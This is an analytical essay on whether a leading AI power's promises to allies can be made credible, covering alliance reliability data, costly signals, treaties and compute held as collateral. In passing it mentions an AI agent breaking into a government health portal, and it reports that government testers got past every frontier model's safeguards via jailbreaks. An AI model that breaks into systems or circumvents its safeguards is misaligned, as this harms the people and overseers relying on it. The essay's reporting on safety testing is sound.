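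The nuclear comparison has a serious weakness. A state that retaliates for a nuclear attack knows the attack has happened, whereas under MAIM a state would have to strike first, based on a judgement about what a rival's research might lead to. Companies use the same data centres to train commercial models and to look for military breakthroughs, and there may be no clear point at which ordinary development becomes a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining escalation thresholds among the "wicked problems" of AI policy, open-ended problems without a purely technical solution.

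A rival would also have to see the danger in time. Satellites can find a large building that uses a lot of electricity, but not a better training method on a researcher's computer. Spies might discover such a method, or might report one that doesn't exist. Greater transparency would reduce such mistakes, but could also show a state that it was certain to lose the race, giving it a reason to attack while it still could.

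Sabotage might not achieve much, either. A developer can restore a damaged training run from a saved copy and move the work to another site. Cyberattacks might then delay it by only a few weeks, and to delay it longer, an attacker would have to consider bombing the territory of a nuclear power. Hendrycks and colleagues answer such doubts with historical examples. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But neither attack took place, and China tested its first bomb in 1964. These cases show that frightened states consider preventive attacks but may decide to live with a rival's new weapon.

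A rival government that doesn't dare to bomb the United States might still consider bombing a data centre in an allied country. This could slow the American AI project, and the rival might hope that Washington would not risk a nuclear war over a building abroad. The ally might have accepted the data centre to make American protection more certain, but it would then be the place where a rival could attack the United States at the lowest risk. Bahrain, a small and crowded island state, could not easily follow the advice to build data centres far from its cities.

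## Why is a promise from a much stronger AI power hard to believe?

Allies can expect a leading power to keep a promise if it would lose at least as much as it would gain by breaking it. Suppose it promises not to use its AI to force trade terms on an ally. Today, breaking that promise would gain it concessions worth 10 but lose it 30, because customers would turn to a rival supplier and other allies would cooperate less. Some years later, its models are far ahead of everyone else's. Breaking the promise would now gain it concessions worth 100 and lose it only 15, because customers have nowhere else to go and allies need its models too much to protest for long.

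If the gain and the cost of breaking the promise change at a steady rate over ten years, they meet at about 27 just before the end of the second year, and the promise fails. Keeping the cost at its original 30 would delay this by only a few months, because the gain grows so quickly.

When an agreement is signed, an ally can already work out that the leading power may later benefit from breaking it. Some governments do keep promises against their interests, but the ally has no reliable way to tell whether it is dealing with one of them. This makes the promise hard to believe even if the minister who signed it was sincere.

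### Powell's account of the problem

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, analyzes the problem in general terms. He asks why states fight destructive wars when they could divide whatever they are fighting over and avoid the destruction. He shows that war can break out even when each side knows everything about the other, and not only when states misjudge each other's strength or resolve, which is a common explanation.

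In his model, two states divide a benefit each year, such as the yield of a territory, while one of them grows stronger. War would destroy part of the benefit. To keep the peace, the rising state must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could expect from fighting now. But part of that offer would be due in later years, when the rising state could take more by force and would refuse to settle for less. If the most it can credibly promise is less than the rival expects from fighting now, the rival attacks while it still has a good chance of winning.

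Suppose the territory yields 100 a year, a war would permanently destroy a fifth of that, and each side has an even chance of winning. If the declining state fights now, it can expect half of the remaining 80, or 40 a year. If the rising state's chance of winning is about to reach 80 per cent, it could soon expect 64 a year from a war. That leaves at most 36 for the declining state, which will fight now if it cares enough about the long run. If the rising state's chance will reach only 70 per cent, the declining state can keep 44 and has no reason to fight.

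Powell states the general condition for a breakdown as follows:

δM₁(t+1) − M₁(t) > B − [M₁(t) + M₂(t)]

Here M₁ is what the rising state can secure by force, M₂ is what its rival can secure by force, B is the total value the two states are dividing, and δ is the weight they give to the next period relative to the present one. The left side measures how much power shifts in one period, and the right side measures what the two states save by not fighting. Bargaining breaks down when the shift is larger than the saving, so a large, sudden shift in power is more dangerous than a slow one.

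Powell's limit on credible promises applies to dependent allies. His conclusion about war does not, because they are not going to attack their protector. Canada or Japan can work out that the leading AI power will not later accept less than it could then take, whatever its present government offers.

Powell also considers bargaining over things that are sources of power, such as the Golan Heights before the 1967 war. A state that gives up such an asset can expect further demands from a stronger opponent. He recounts the political scientist James Fearon's surprising result that the states never fight if each concession shifts power only slightly. Instead, one side makes a series of demands, each just small enough for the other to accept. Something similar could happen to an ally that gives up its own AI developers or its control over scarce chipmaking tools in return for a promise of access.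 Each step might look reasonable, but the ally would be giving away what it could have used to hold the leader to its word.

### Power shift and type shift

*Demonstrating Restraint* applies this reasoning to AI, though it is about reassuring adversaries rather than allies. It identifies two difficulties, which it calls power shift and type shift.

A penalty large enough to make the leader keep its promise today may be too small after it has gained much more power. If AI produces enormous economic growth, for example, a sum that would now hurt the US Treasury could become trivial. Damage to a government's reputation may also matter less. States can usually hold each other to their word because they will have to deal with each other again, but a state with a decisive advantage might hardly need the others.

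This also makes good behaviour hard to interpret. A government that planned to abuse its advantage would have every reason to act with restraint until it had that advantage. Patell and Guest, who wrote the paper, think domination would have some lasting downside, since the leader would rule as a tyrant instead of prospering with other countries' goodwill. But they doubt that this alone would be enough to deter the leader.

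Type shift is a change in the leading power's aims. In game theory, a state's "type" is the hidden characteristics that determine what it wants, and standard signalling models assume that it stays fixed. But governments lose elections, and the people in office may want more once they are able to get it. Even if each new American administration had a 90 per cent chance of keeping an inherited promise, the chance that five in a row would keep it would be only about 59 per cent.

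Payne (2026) writes in *A Fading Western Alliance System?* that within a generation, many in the United States came to see the costs and risks of its military commitments as unacceptable. A change of president may not restore trust. Joe Biden pledged to restore American credibility but then withdrew US forces from Afghanistan without consulting partners who had fought there, according to The Strategist's *Australia and Japan are stewards of a wavering order*.

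Opinion polls show how fast foreigners' trust can fall. Policy Circle's *US allies are learning to live without its trust* reports a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026 in which 35 per cent of Canadians called the United States a reliable partner, down from 83 per cent four years earlier. The share of Germans who trusted Washington fell from 60 to 23 per cent between 2023 and 2026. These declines probably reflect what people thought of the US government and its policies, since the country did not become much weaker in those years.

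These polls were not about AI, and a different president might win back much of the lost trust. But Canadian trust fell by 48 percentage points in four years, and a country may spend ten years building hospital systems around an American model.

Allied governments have been slower than their voters to move away from the United States. The Strategist finds that America's core allies have not hedged as widely as many predicted. Van Hooft reports that Poland has repeatedly asked to join NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements, even though the Trump administration threatened to leave NATO after allies declined to send their navies to the Persian Gulf. Poland may trust Washington, or it may see no better option. Van Hooft also finds that France, Britain and Germany are coordinating with each other on deterrence, which looks more like insurance than a sign of trust in Washington.

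### What is different for an ally

An adversary that fears American AI, such as China, can threaten to attack before the United States gets too far ahead. Such a war would be terrible for the United States even if it won, so Washington has a selfish reason to reassure Beijing. Australia cannot make this threat. It can withhold cooperation or buy from someone else, but those penalties matter less as American models pull ahead.

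The leader usually has less to gain from breaking a promise to an ally than to another country, because it can get much of what it wants from an ally by asking. It already uses its allies' bases and sells to their companies.

Domestic opinion may also make promises to allies more believable. Patell and Guest doubt that American voters would punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, but voters may feel differently about allies. A July 2025 survey by the Chicago Council on Global Affairs found American public support for alliances at a record high. That support did not prevent the threats against Greenland the following winter, so a president can evidently take considerable risks with an alliance that voters like.

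An ally also needs the leader to protect it, and unlike a promise not to coerce, a promise to protect requires the leader to act, perhaps at the worst possible moment. Suppose that during a wave of cyberattacks, the leader would lose 40 units of value by lending an ally scarce computing power and 30 in goodwill by refusing. It would refuse even if it had no hostile intentions and no great lead over anyone. It might not even have to refuse openly, since a week's delay could do the ally as much damage.

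Distance weakens AI promises less than it weakens nuclear guarantees. Van Hooft points out that the United States is far from the allies it protects and could step back from them to save itself. But a flaw in software that American hospitals share with hospitals in Seoul endangers both, however far apart they are. A promise to repair that flaw is easier to believe than a promise to lend computers during an emergency, because the leading power needs the repair anyway.

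### How often do allies keep their promises in war?

There is no long record of AI commitments to study, but political scientists have counted how often states keep military ones. Early studies suggested that allies joined their partners in war only about a quarter of the time. *Reevaluating Alliance Reliability* (Leeds, Long and Mitchell, 2000) argues that this figure might be misleading, because many treaties promise much less than people assume. Some require only neutrality or consultation, and others apply only to certain enemies or regions.

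The Southeast Asian alliance SEATO obliged the United States to defend members only against communist aggression, so the United States had no duty under it to defend Pakistan, a member, against India in 1971. Leeds and colleagues compared what states did with what they had specifically promised, using cases from 1816 to the Second World War, and found that states had kept their commitments 74.5 per cent of the time.

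Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018), in *Reassessing the fulfillment of alliance commitments in war*, extended the period to 2003 and found that states fulfilled their alliance commitments in war 50 per cent of the time, or 41 per cent for defence pacts alone. The overall rate differed sharply before and after 1945. The Cato Institute (2023) quotes rates of 66 per cent before the Second World War and 22 per cent afterwards from a recent study, apparently this one.

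That last figure comes from *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm, 2023), a report for the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment that explains how Berkemeier and Fuhrmann counted cases. Each case is a war that triggered one alliance's promise, so a single war can appear several times. The war had to be between states and kill at least 500 people in battle within a year. An ally counted as keeping a promise to defend its partner only if it joined the war, which meant sending at least 1,000 troops or losing at least 100 people in battle.

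These rules yield 59 cases before 1945 and 43 afterwards. Storm also gives a rate of 13.95 per cent for defence alliances, which probably refers to the later period, since six out of 43 is 13.95 per cent. With so few cases, a handful of unusual wars can change the result a lot.

The data imply that the United States kept none of its alliance commitments between 1945 and 2003, but Storm found only five cases after excluding wars in which it had no duty to fight or needed help itself. Two of the five came from the 1969 Football War between Honduras and El Salvador, when the United States had defence commitments to both sides and could not keep one without breaking the other.

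Another was the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1958, when the United States escorted Taiwanese supply ships and provided missiles but did not join the fighting. The dataset lists this as a broken promise. Yet almost all American bilateral defence treaties require each party only to "act to meet the common danger in accordance with its constitutional processes", and support short of war may well meet that requirement. The dataset's rules also exclude the attacks of 11 September 2001 because the attackers were not a state, although NATO has invoked its mutual-defence clause only in response to those attacks.

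The most recent estimate is more encouraging. *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?* (Chiba, Johnson and Leeds, 2025) finds that states fulfilled about two-thirds of the alliances that wars invoked over two centuries. It also finds that states were less reliable after 1945, especially in alliances with many members, but attributes much of the drop in those alliances to a few closely related cases. The overall rate is probably between a half and three-quarters, and the evidence since 1945 is too thin to support a precise figure.

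Following earlier work by Leeds, Long argues in *A Winning Proposition?* that whether a state honours an alliance depends on what has changed since it signed the treaty. This fits the concern about power shift and type shift, because AI could change a leader's position much faster than a treaty partner expects.

### Why doubtful promises are tested more often

A state that believes an alliance will hold has good reason not to attack, so the firmest promises may never appear in these studies. Suppose there are 100 firm alliances, whose members would keep their word 90 per cent of the time, and 25 doubtful ones, whose members would keep it 20 per cent of the time. Attackers challenge only 10 of the firm alliances but 20 of the doubtful ones. Allies keep their word in 9 of the firm cases and 4 of the doubtful ones, so a researcher sees 13 promises kept out of 30, or 43 per cent. If attackers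 had challenged every alliance, the rate would have been 76 per cent.

Storm finds signs that something like this affects the data. Wars tested only 19 per cent of the defence alliances active between 1945 and 2003, compared with 53 per cent in the earlier period. Only five of the 19 active American defence alliances were tested, and NATO was not among them. Nuclear weapons may have deterred attacks on the strongest alliances, which would make the tested alliances look worse than alliances in general. But an alliance may also go untested because nobody wanted to attack its members, so a long peace does not prove that the promise would have been kept.

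Deterrence does less to keep AI commitments from being tested. The OpenAI agent that broke into the Medicare portal did so regardless of how firmly Washington supported Australia. A promise to report accidents is tested whenever one occurs, and a firmer promise does not make accidents less likely. AI harms could therefore give a fairer sample of how well leading powers keep their word, but only if the victims find out.

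A leading power can choose when to break a promise of restraint, and it has most reason to do so when it is strong and its ally has few alternatives. Its good behaviour beforehand is therefore weak evidence of how it will act then.

### Could a leader gain a decisive advantage?

In the worst version of the power shift, AI gives one state a decisive strategic advantage, though some researchers doubt that it can. Patell and Guest cite Coates, who concludes that even a state that alone had very powerful AI would be unlikely to gain such an advantage.

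The main obstacle to a state imposing its will on a nuclear power is retaliation. The state would have to reduce the expected damage from a counterattack to a level it was willing to bear. Against a rival with nuclear submarines, it would have to find the submarines or stop nearly all their missiles. Better AI models would not be enough unless they also led to the necessary sensors and weapons, and the state would have to trust these to work the first time.

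This argument is reassuring for China and Russia, and to some extent for France, but much less so for Australia or Brazil, which have no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A leader might be unable to dominate its main rival and still have far more power over its allies than it has today. For most middle powers, a lead much smaller than a decisive one would therefore be dangerous, so doubts about whether a decisive lead is possible offer them little reassurance.

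The leading power's advantage might also be brief. Rivals may copy its methods or find other sources of strength, in which case a promise has to hold only until they catch up. In the example at the start, the leading power gained 100 and lost 15 by breaking its promise. If rivals were going to catch up in three years and could then help inflict another 120 in losses, the total loss would be 135, which is more than the gain, so it would again have reason to keep the promise. But a president who expects to be out of office by then may not care about the later losses. The leading power could also use those three years to obtain something lasting, such as territory or a treaty on its own terms.

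### Would the leader still want partners?

A leading AI power in a close race has good reason to treat its allies well. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) finds support for alliances among experts aligned with both American parties, though their reasons differ somewhat. The former Biden officials Kurt Campbell and Rush Doshi want to build up Asian allies' capabilities, including non-military ones. The Republican-aligned Elbridge Colby and the Democrat-aligned Ely Ratner stress that alliances must bring the United States clear, concrete benefits.

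An ally that provides such benefits may be safer than one that relies on goodwill, at least while those benefits matter. But the leader needs help most when its rival is close behind. If it pulls far ahead, it needs partners much less, just as they lose their ability to punish it.

Recent history offers some evidence that a much stronger power can keep its promises. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States had no equal rival and could have abandoned many of its Cold War alliances. Defense Priorities notes that it expanded them instead, and that American alliances have lasted more than 40 years on average. Habit, trade and shared values may keep an alliance going after its original purpose has disappeared. But the United States had little to gain from coercing Germany or Japan in the 1990s. A country with a huge advantage in AI might have much more to gain from coercing its allies,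 and nobody has seen how a democracy behaves in that position.

### How much can domestic institutions do?

IGCC's *Why Democracies Aren't More Reliable Alliance Partners* reports research finding that a state's reliability depends on its strategic situation and its opportunities to renege, rather than on its domestic institutions. This weakens the case that courts, legislatures and elections would make it harder for a leading AI power to break its word.

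Patell and Guest argue that American presidents already have considerable freedom to use force. The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war, but presidents ordered air strikes in Libya in 2011, Syria in 2018 and Iran in 2025 without its prior approval. The law normally requires a president to inform the intelligence committees of covert action, but in extraordinary circumstances he can limit notice to eight senior members of Congress. An AI operation against a foreign government could be secret and over within hours, leaving legislators little time to object. Institutions are more useful against slow, public breaches, such as dropping a treaty or blocking an ally's access to a model for months.

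### When partial confidence is enough

An adversary does not have to trust the United States completely to decide against a preventive war. Patell and Guest point out that it may be unsure whether a decisive advantage is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether the United States would then use it to destroy other states. If an adversary puts these chances at 50, 40 and 30 per cent, each assuming the one before, the overall risk is 6 per cent. Halving the last figure would cut the risk to 3 per cent. Even a modest reassurance could matter, because the adversary must weigh that risk against the near certainty of a terrible war.

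An ally instead has to decide how much to rely on the leader for each service. Suppose a backup for its power grid's cyber defences would cost 80, and the ally would lose 200 if the leader failed it and it had no backup. If the ally puts the chance of failure at 50 per cent, its expected loss without the backup is 100, so the backup is worth buying. If better assurances lower that estimate to 30 per cent, the expected loss falls to 60 and the ally can reasonably do without the backup. If the backup cost only 50, the ally should buy it in either case.

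## What would make it costly for the leader to break its word?

An ally deciding whether to do without a backup for its power grid needs an assurance that a dishonest leader would not give. A friendly speech is not enough, because any leader can make one. Scholars of international relations have therefore studied costly signals, which *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides into two kinds. A leader ties its hands if it arranges to suffer later for breaking its word, for example by making a promise so publicly that voters would punish it for backing out. It sinks costs if it pays up front for an action such as mobilising troops.

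Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020) classifies these signals by when the leader incurs the cost and whether the cost depends on what it does afterwards. The two distinctions give four kinds of signal, adding installment costs and reducible costs to Fearon's list.

| Kind of signal | When the leader pays | Military example | AI example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A president publicly promises to defend an ally and would lose face by abandoning it | A president publicly promises that allies will get each new model within a month of American customers |
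| Sunk costs | At once, whatever it does later | A state builds a base on an ally's soil | The leader pays for repairs to software in allied hospitals |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | The state pays to run the base each year | The leader commits to ten years of funding for a joint warning centre |
| Reducible costs | At once, but it recovers some or all of the cost if it does what it said | A state builds bomb shelters, which will reduce its losses if it carries out a threat to fight | The leader leaves a deposit with a third party and gets it back by keeping its promise |

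Most real signals combine different kinds of cost. An overseas nuclear base costs money to build and then to run, and Quek roughly estimates the running cost of a NATO base at $260 million a year. The leader may also stop paying, so a warning centre with ten years of promised funding could close after two, unless closing it would be embarrassing or expensive.

Quek tested the four signals on 1,707 American adults in December 2017. Each participant read about a country that had threatened war over territory and sent a signal with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale. They judged how likely the country was to carry out its threat. At a cost of 10, every kind of signal made the threat more believable. At a cost of 2, only the reducible kind did, where the country would recover its costs by carrying out its threat.

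That is encouraging for anyone designing a deposit, but the participants were judging threats between unnamed countries, and a foreign ministry may judge a promise of restraint differently. The experiment also measured only what people find convincing, and an expensive gesture can convince people without being good evidence.

### Why money spent up front may prove nothing

Suppose a leading power's allies will keep cooperating only if they believe it will never use its AI to coerce them. Their cooperation is worth 40 to any leader. An aggressive leader expects to gain another 45 by coercing them once its models are far enough ahead, while a restrained leader does not want to coerce them. Being believed is therefore worth 85 to the aggressive leader and 40 to the restrained one.

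The allies ask the leader for a large payment as proof of good intentions. If they ask for 30, both an aggressive leader and a restrained one will pay, so the allies learn nothing. If they ask for 60, only the aggressive leader will pay. The aggressive leader would refuse only if they asked for more than 85, and the restrained leader would refuse at a much lower amount.

*Demonstrating Restraint* makes this argument about adversaries. A costly signal, such as spending money, can usually show that a state is willing to fight, because a bluffing state would gain less from being believed. But with a promise of restraint, a dishonest leader gains more from being believed than an honest one would. This remains true when the future is uncertain. If the aggressive leader sees only a one in ten chance of getting far enough ahead, being believed is worth 44.5 to it, which is still more than 40.

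The argument is weaker for allies than for adversaries in one respect, because a restrained leader and an aggressive one may not value cooperation equally. A restrained leader that expects to trade with its allies for decades might value their trust at 100. It would accept a loss of 90 to be believed, while an aggressive leader that valued their trust less would not. But the allies would have to know these values to decide how large a loss to require, and an aggressive leader would also claim to care about the long run.

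A penalty for breaking the promise works better. If the penalty is 50, even an aggressive leader, who would gain 45 by coercing the allies, would end up 5 worse off. A restrained leader never incurs the penalty. The allies still can't tell which kind of leader they are dealing with, but they no longer need to, and the penalty would apply equally to the next president. But it has to stay larger than the gain from coercion, which is difficult if AI makes the leader much more powerful.

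### What made nuclear guarantees work

During the Cold War, the United States tried several ways to convince others that it would risk nuclear war for its allies. Fuhrmann and Sechser (2014), in *To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs*, compared two of them. They identified all 23 publicly known cases between 1945 and 2000 in which a state had stationed nuclear weapons abroad, and checked whether the host countries were attacked less often than others. Hosting the weapons made no measurable difference, but countries with a nuclear-armed ally were attacked less often, and these alliances deterred attacks far better than ordinary ones.

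A public treaty mainly ties a state's hands, while much of the cost of stationing weapons abroad is sunk or paid in installments, so the result suggests that a formal promise can be worth more than expensive equipment. But governments do not choose host countries at random. If they send weapons to the allies most at risk of attack, a simple comparison with other allies would understate the benefit of the weapons.

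Small forces of soldiers, known as tripwires, were also supposed to tie a state's hands. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that the few thousand American troops in West Berlin could not stop the Soviet army but protected the city anyway. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he thought the United States would then have to fight.

*The Truth About Tripwires* (Reiter and Poast 2021) argues from three cases that small tripwire forces do little to deter an attack. North Korea did not invade South Korea in 1949, when the United States had a substantial force there, but did invade in 1950, when only a small force remained. The paper also argues that Germany would not have invaded Belgium in 1914 if Britain had already stationed enough troops there, though nobody can test that claim. Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade Berlin, so there may have been no attack for the garrison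 there to deter.

A tripwire, a small force stationed in an ally's territory so that an attack would draw in the country that sent it, might fail for two reasons. First, the deaths of its troops do not always lead that country into a wider war. German submarines attacked two American destroyers in October 1941 and killed 126 Americans, but President Roosevelt did not retaliate. The United States also withdrew from Beirut and Mogadishu after losing troops there. Second, an attacker may win before help arrives. In a 2016 war game by the research organisation RAND, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Riga and Tallinn in about 60 hours.

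The Korean comparison is less conclusive than it looks because the number of American troops was not the only thing that changed between the two dates. The Soviet Union also tested its first atomic bomb, and the Communists won the Chinese civil war. Some scholars still defend tripwires. *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* (2018), a University of Chicago dissertation, argues that nationalism makes it hard for a state to abandon an ally after losing soldiers there. But the examples from 1941, Beirut and Mogadishu show that a state can still do so.

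Measures that deter an enemy may not reassure an ally. In *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg advised the United States against permanently basing thousands of troops in Poland. They thought unmanned weapons and offshore forces would reassure NATO allies better than vulnerable ground troops. According to a commentary, *Reassurance and Deterrence in Asia*, they argued in a later article, "Trivial Tripwires?" (2022), that an ally's confidence depends on both its protector's resolve and its protector's capabilities. An ally may therefore doubt even a determined protector if that protector lacks the means to help.

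### Which of these lessons apply to AI?

Fuhrmann and Sechser's finding applies best to a promise to help an ally against another state. A government planning a cyberattack on South Korean power stations might hesitate if the United States had publicly promised to respond. The finding is weaker evidence about a promise to keep supplying models or to report accidents, because Fuhrmann and Sechser counted attacks by other states and did not study how the protector itself behaved.

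A few American liaison officers in an allied cyber command would be a weak tripwire. Their presence would not oblige Washington to lend computing power during a crisis, and cyberattacks do not usually kill anyone whose death the public would want to avenge. An attack could also be over within hours, much faster than the invasion in the RAND war game. The ally would be better off with a capable model already running on its own servers and staff who know how to use it, because the ally could then start defending itself before Washington decided whether to help.

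A leading power may also refuse to bind itself. *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility* (Reiter 2025) argues that scholars have misread the Cold War and that governments carefully avoid binding commitments because they fear being dragged into the wrong war. Instead, they choose promises that leave them a way out. The North Atlantic Treaty, for example, lets each member decide what kind of help to give.

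Reiter's argument should worry allies less when a promise concerns AI than when it concerns war. A promise to report an accident within two days could never force a president to risk a nuclear exchange. A government would have more reason to hesitate over a promise to supply every future model, since one might turn out to be dangerous. Commerce Secretary Lutnick kept some flexibility in June by reserving the right to change the list of approved organisations at any time.

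An ally may not want the firmest guarantee. *How Credible Nuclear Security Guarantees Backfire* argues that when nuclear guarantees are credible, the protected states sometimes distance themselves from their protectors, set limits on them or build up their own forces. A country that hosted a leading power's data centres in return for guaranteed access might eventually react the same way.

### How firmly can law bind the leader?

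A government can make its promise harder for its successors to break by writing it into law. In the United States, how much harder depends on who can undo that law.

| Legal tie | Who could undo it | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | The president, probably without Congress | After the notice period, often six months or a year |
| Statute | Congress and the president together, or the president alone if the law allows a waiver | Months or years to repeal, but days to waive |
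| Legislative oversight | The majority on a committee, or officials who withhold information from it | Immediately |
| Export exemption in a regulation | The department that issued it | Days |

Joining a treaty requires the consent of two-thirds of the US Senate, but leaving one is easier. In December 1978 President Jimmy Carter gave a year's notice that the United States would end its defence treaty with Taiwan. Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case without deciding whether Carter had needed congressional approval.

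Martin (2010), in *International Institutions*, notes that scholars usually treat commitment and signalling as alternative ways for institutions to affect what states do. A treaty can both commit a government and signal its intentions. Winning over 67 senators takes a lot of effort, but an aggressive government might make that effort too, since it is spent whether or not the government later keeps its word. The commitment is more valuable than the signal, partly because of the notice period. A country that relied on American models could use a year's notice to find replacements, whereas allies had no notice in June 2026.

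After Carter gave notice, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979, which is still in force. It says that the United States will make available the weapons Taiwan needs to defend itself. The act is probably the best American precedent for a law promising allies access to frontier models. But it lets the president and Congress decide what Taiwan needs. In 2011 the Obama administration declined to sell Taiwan new F-16 fighters and offered to upgrade its old ones instead. A future administration might similarly offer an ally an older AI model instead of the newest one.

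Congress could pass a more specific law on AI, such as one forbidding the Commerce Department to cut off listed allies without ninety days' notice. A president who wanted to repeal the law would need both houses of Congress. However, national security laws often let the president waive them, and a president could sign a waiver in a day. How well the law protected an ally would therefore depend on its waiver clause.

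Legislative oversight is weaker, because it usually gives Congress information rather than control. *Demonstrating Restraint* identifies several ways an AI operation might escape notice. The defense secretary can limit reports on the most secret weapons programmes to a few people on the congressional committees. A president who launches a covert action without first telling Congress must inform the intelligence committees "in a timely fashion", a phrase that Congress and the White House have interpreted differently.

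Congress could set a fixed deadline for those reports and ban the special secrecy for weapons developed with AI. It would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill, which did not pass, would have required the president to consult Congress about combat operations that involved service members and lasted more than a week. An AI attack might meet neither condition. Even good oversight would give foreign governments no rights, and a committee chair can decline to hold a hearing on how an export order affected Canada.

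An export exemption modelled on AUKUS would protect an ally more directly against an order like the one in June. Australia and Britain got their exemption for defence trade through a law that Congress passed in December 2023 and a State Department rule that followed in 2024. The rule excludes a list of sensitive technologies from the exemption, and the department can change that list. A similar list could make an exemption for frontier models almost worthless, because Commerce could add each new model to it.

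Commerce also often makes new export rules effective on the day it publishes them. The exemption would be much safer if Congress wrote its main terms into a statute and stated that a confidential letter to one company could not override them. The statute would still bind only the government, so a developer could raise its prices or serve its American customers first even without an export order.

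These legal ties would mostly slow a leader down, so something else has to penalize a breach. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran included such a penalty. If a participant complained that Iran was seriously breaking the agreement, United Nations sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this mechanism in 2025.

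A group of middle powers could agree that certain trade benefits for American technology companies would end thirty days after a cut-off of AI access unless most of the group voted to keep them. Without this automatic penalty, each government might be tempted to let the matter drop and hope for better treatment than its neighbours. But an automatic penalty can also punish a mistake, so the group would have to define a cut-off carefully enough that a two-day outage at a data centre would not start a trade dispute.

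### Computers as collateral

In escrow, a third party holds something valuable and returns it only if the owner keeps an agreement. Money does not work well because the owner has to get it back eventually, so a leading power could keep its promise until the repayment date and break it the next day.

*Demonstrating Restraint* suggests using computing power as collateral. The leading power would place a large number of AI chips in countries it does not control and use them over the internet. It would never need to bring them home, so the arrangement could last indefinitely. If the leading power broke its promise, the host countries could seize or destroy the chips.

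Suppose the leader would gain 10 a year by cutting off its partners, and all its computing capacity is worth 100 a year. If the partners host 20 per cent of that capacity and could seize it, the leader would lose 20 a year to gain 10, so it would keep its promise. If they host only 5 per cent, it would lose 5 to gain 10, so it would break its promise. The partners need to host more than 10 per cent for the leader to lose more than it gains by breaking its promise.

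They are probably well below 20 per cent today. By Merchant's figures, only about a tenth of the world's supercomputing capacity is outside the United States and China, and not all of that is American.

Chips are better collateral than cash if AI becomes much more powerful. Cutting off partners might then be worth 50 a year to the leader, and a fixed penalty of 20 would no longer deter it. But if the leader's computing capacity had risen in value to 500 a year, the partners' 20 per cent would be worth 100. The collateral could therefore grow with the leader's incentive to break its word, as long as the partners' share didn't shrink.

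The example's assumption that the leader could not replace what it lost is too optimistic. If the leader could rebuild the missing capacity at home within a year, it would lose 20 once but gain 10 every year. Leaving aside the price of the new chips, its total gains from a cut-off would exceed its loss after two years. Collateral therefore works best against a short cut-off, or when shortages of chips and electricity make rebuilding slow.

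*Demonstrating Restraint* considers it very unlikely that the United States would agree to such an arrangement today. But a weaker version exists wherever American companies have built data centres abroad for commercial reasons. Even without a formal agreement making these data centres collateral, the host government can send in the police or cut off the electricity.

### How might the leader escape the penalty?

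A much stronger state could take back by force the computers it had placed abroad as collateral. As a partial answer, *Demonstrating Restraint* suggests that the country holding them could destroy them as soon as it saw the leader attack someone else, so the leader would have to act against two countries at once. This helps less if an ally holds the collateral for its own protection, because the leader would have to act in only one place. That ally may also depend on the leader's armed forces for its defence and would be very reluctant to confront them over a data centre. A neutral country might be a better host.

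Washington could also act through the companies. Merchant warns that American-run data centres abroad give the US government "jurisdictional hooks", meaning that it could order the operator to restrict the use of computers already in Australia. The operator might erase the models and lock the chips from California, so that the host could not use them to replace the service it had lost. But the leader would have lost the chips too, so the penalty would remain. The host needs physical control of the site and its power supply, so that the operator cannot lock it out and keep using the chips.

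Relocation is harder to prevent because it can look like ordinary business. Companies replace their AI chips every few years, so a leader that planned to break its promise could send the new ones to Texas and stop upgrading its sites abroad. The partners' share might fall from 20 to 5 per cent without any breach. An agreement could require the leader to keep a minimum share abroad, and the hosts could monitor deliveries. A steady fall in the share would at least give them some warning.

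The hosts also have to act together. If four partners each hold 5 per cent and two stay out of the dispute, the leader loses 10 per cent, which cancels out its gain from breaking the promise. If three stay out, the leader gains more than it loses. It could try to keep some hosts out of the dispute by offering them continued access. A partner that hosts nothing is in an even weaker position, since it would need other countries to seize computers on its behalf and accept the consequences.

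Finally, the leader must trust that the hosts will not seize its computers without good cause. A new government might want the chips for its own companies, or threaten to seize them in a dispute over fishing rights. The host's promise not to do this has the same weakness as the leader's promise to the host, and American companies would build less in any country they distrusted. One remedy would be to let the host cut the power immediately after an apparent breach, but keep or destroy the chips only after an independent panel had ruled in its favour. A host that had acted without cause would then have to restore the power and pay for the interruption.

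## How could a dependent state check a promise, or build it into the technology?

A penalty for breaking a promise works only if somebody notices the breach. A dependent state can check some promises by itself. If a developer has promised British hospitals the same model as American ones, officials can ask the model the same thousand questions through accounts in London and New York and compare the answers. But someone has to look inside the company to find out whether it guards its models against theft, or whether its staff are already using a stronger model that outsiders have never heard of.

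### What Britain can test, and who decides

Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-funded government body that regularly tests frontier models, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. It measures how well models can break into computer systems, write software and help with biology and chemistry, and how easily people can get round their safeguards. It publishes general reports as well as results for individual models, as it did for Claude Mythos Preview in April.

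Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology summarised the first of these general reports in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. The AI Security Institute's testers got past the safeguards of every system they tested. But finding a universal jailbreak, which works against a model's safety rules in general, took them several hours with a newer model, up from minutes with the previous generation.

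The institute has no legal power to delay a release, and it sees new models early only because developers have voluntarily agreed to provide them. In September 2026 it lost some of that access. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting the institute test it first. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that the institute's director told the chair of a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the United States had the model. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the institute until American officials had tested them. A US official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. Yet the institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September, so the policy was either new or not applied consistently.

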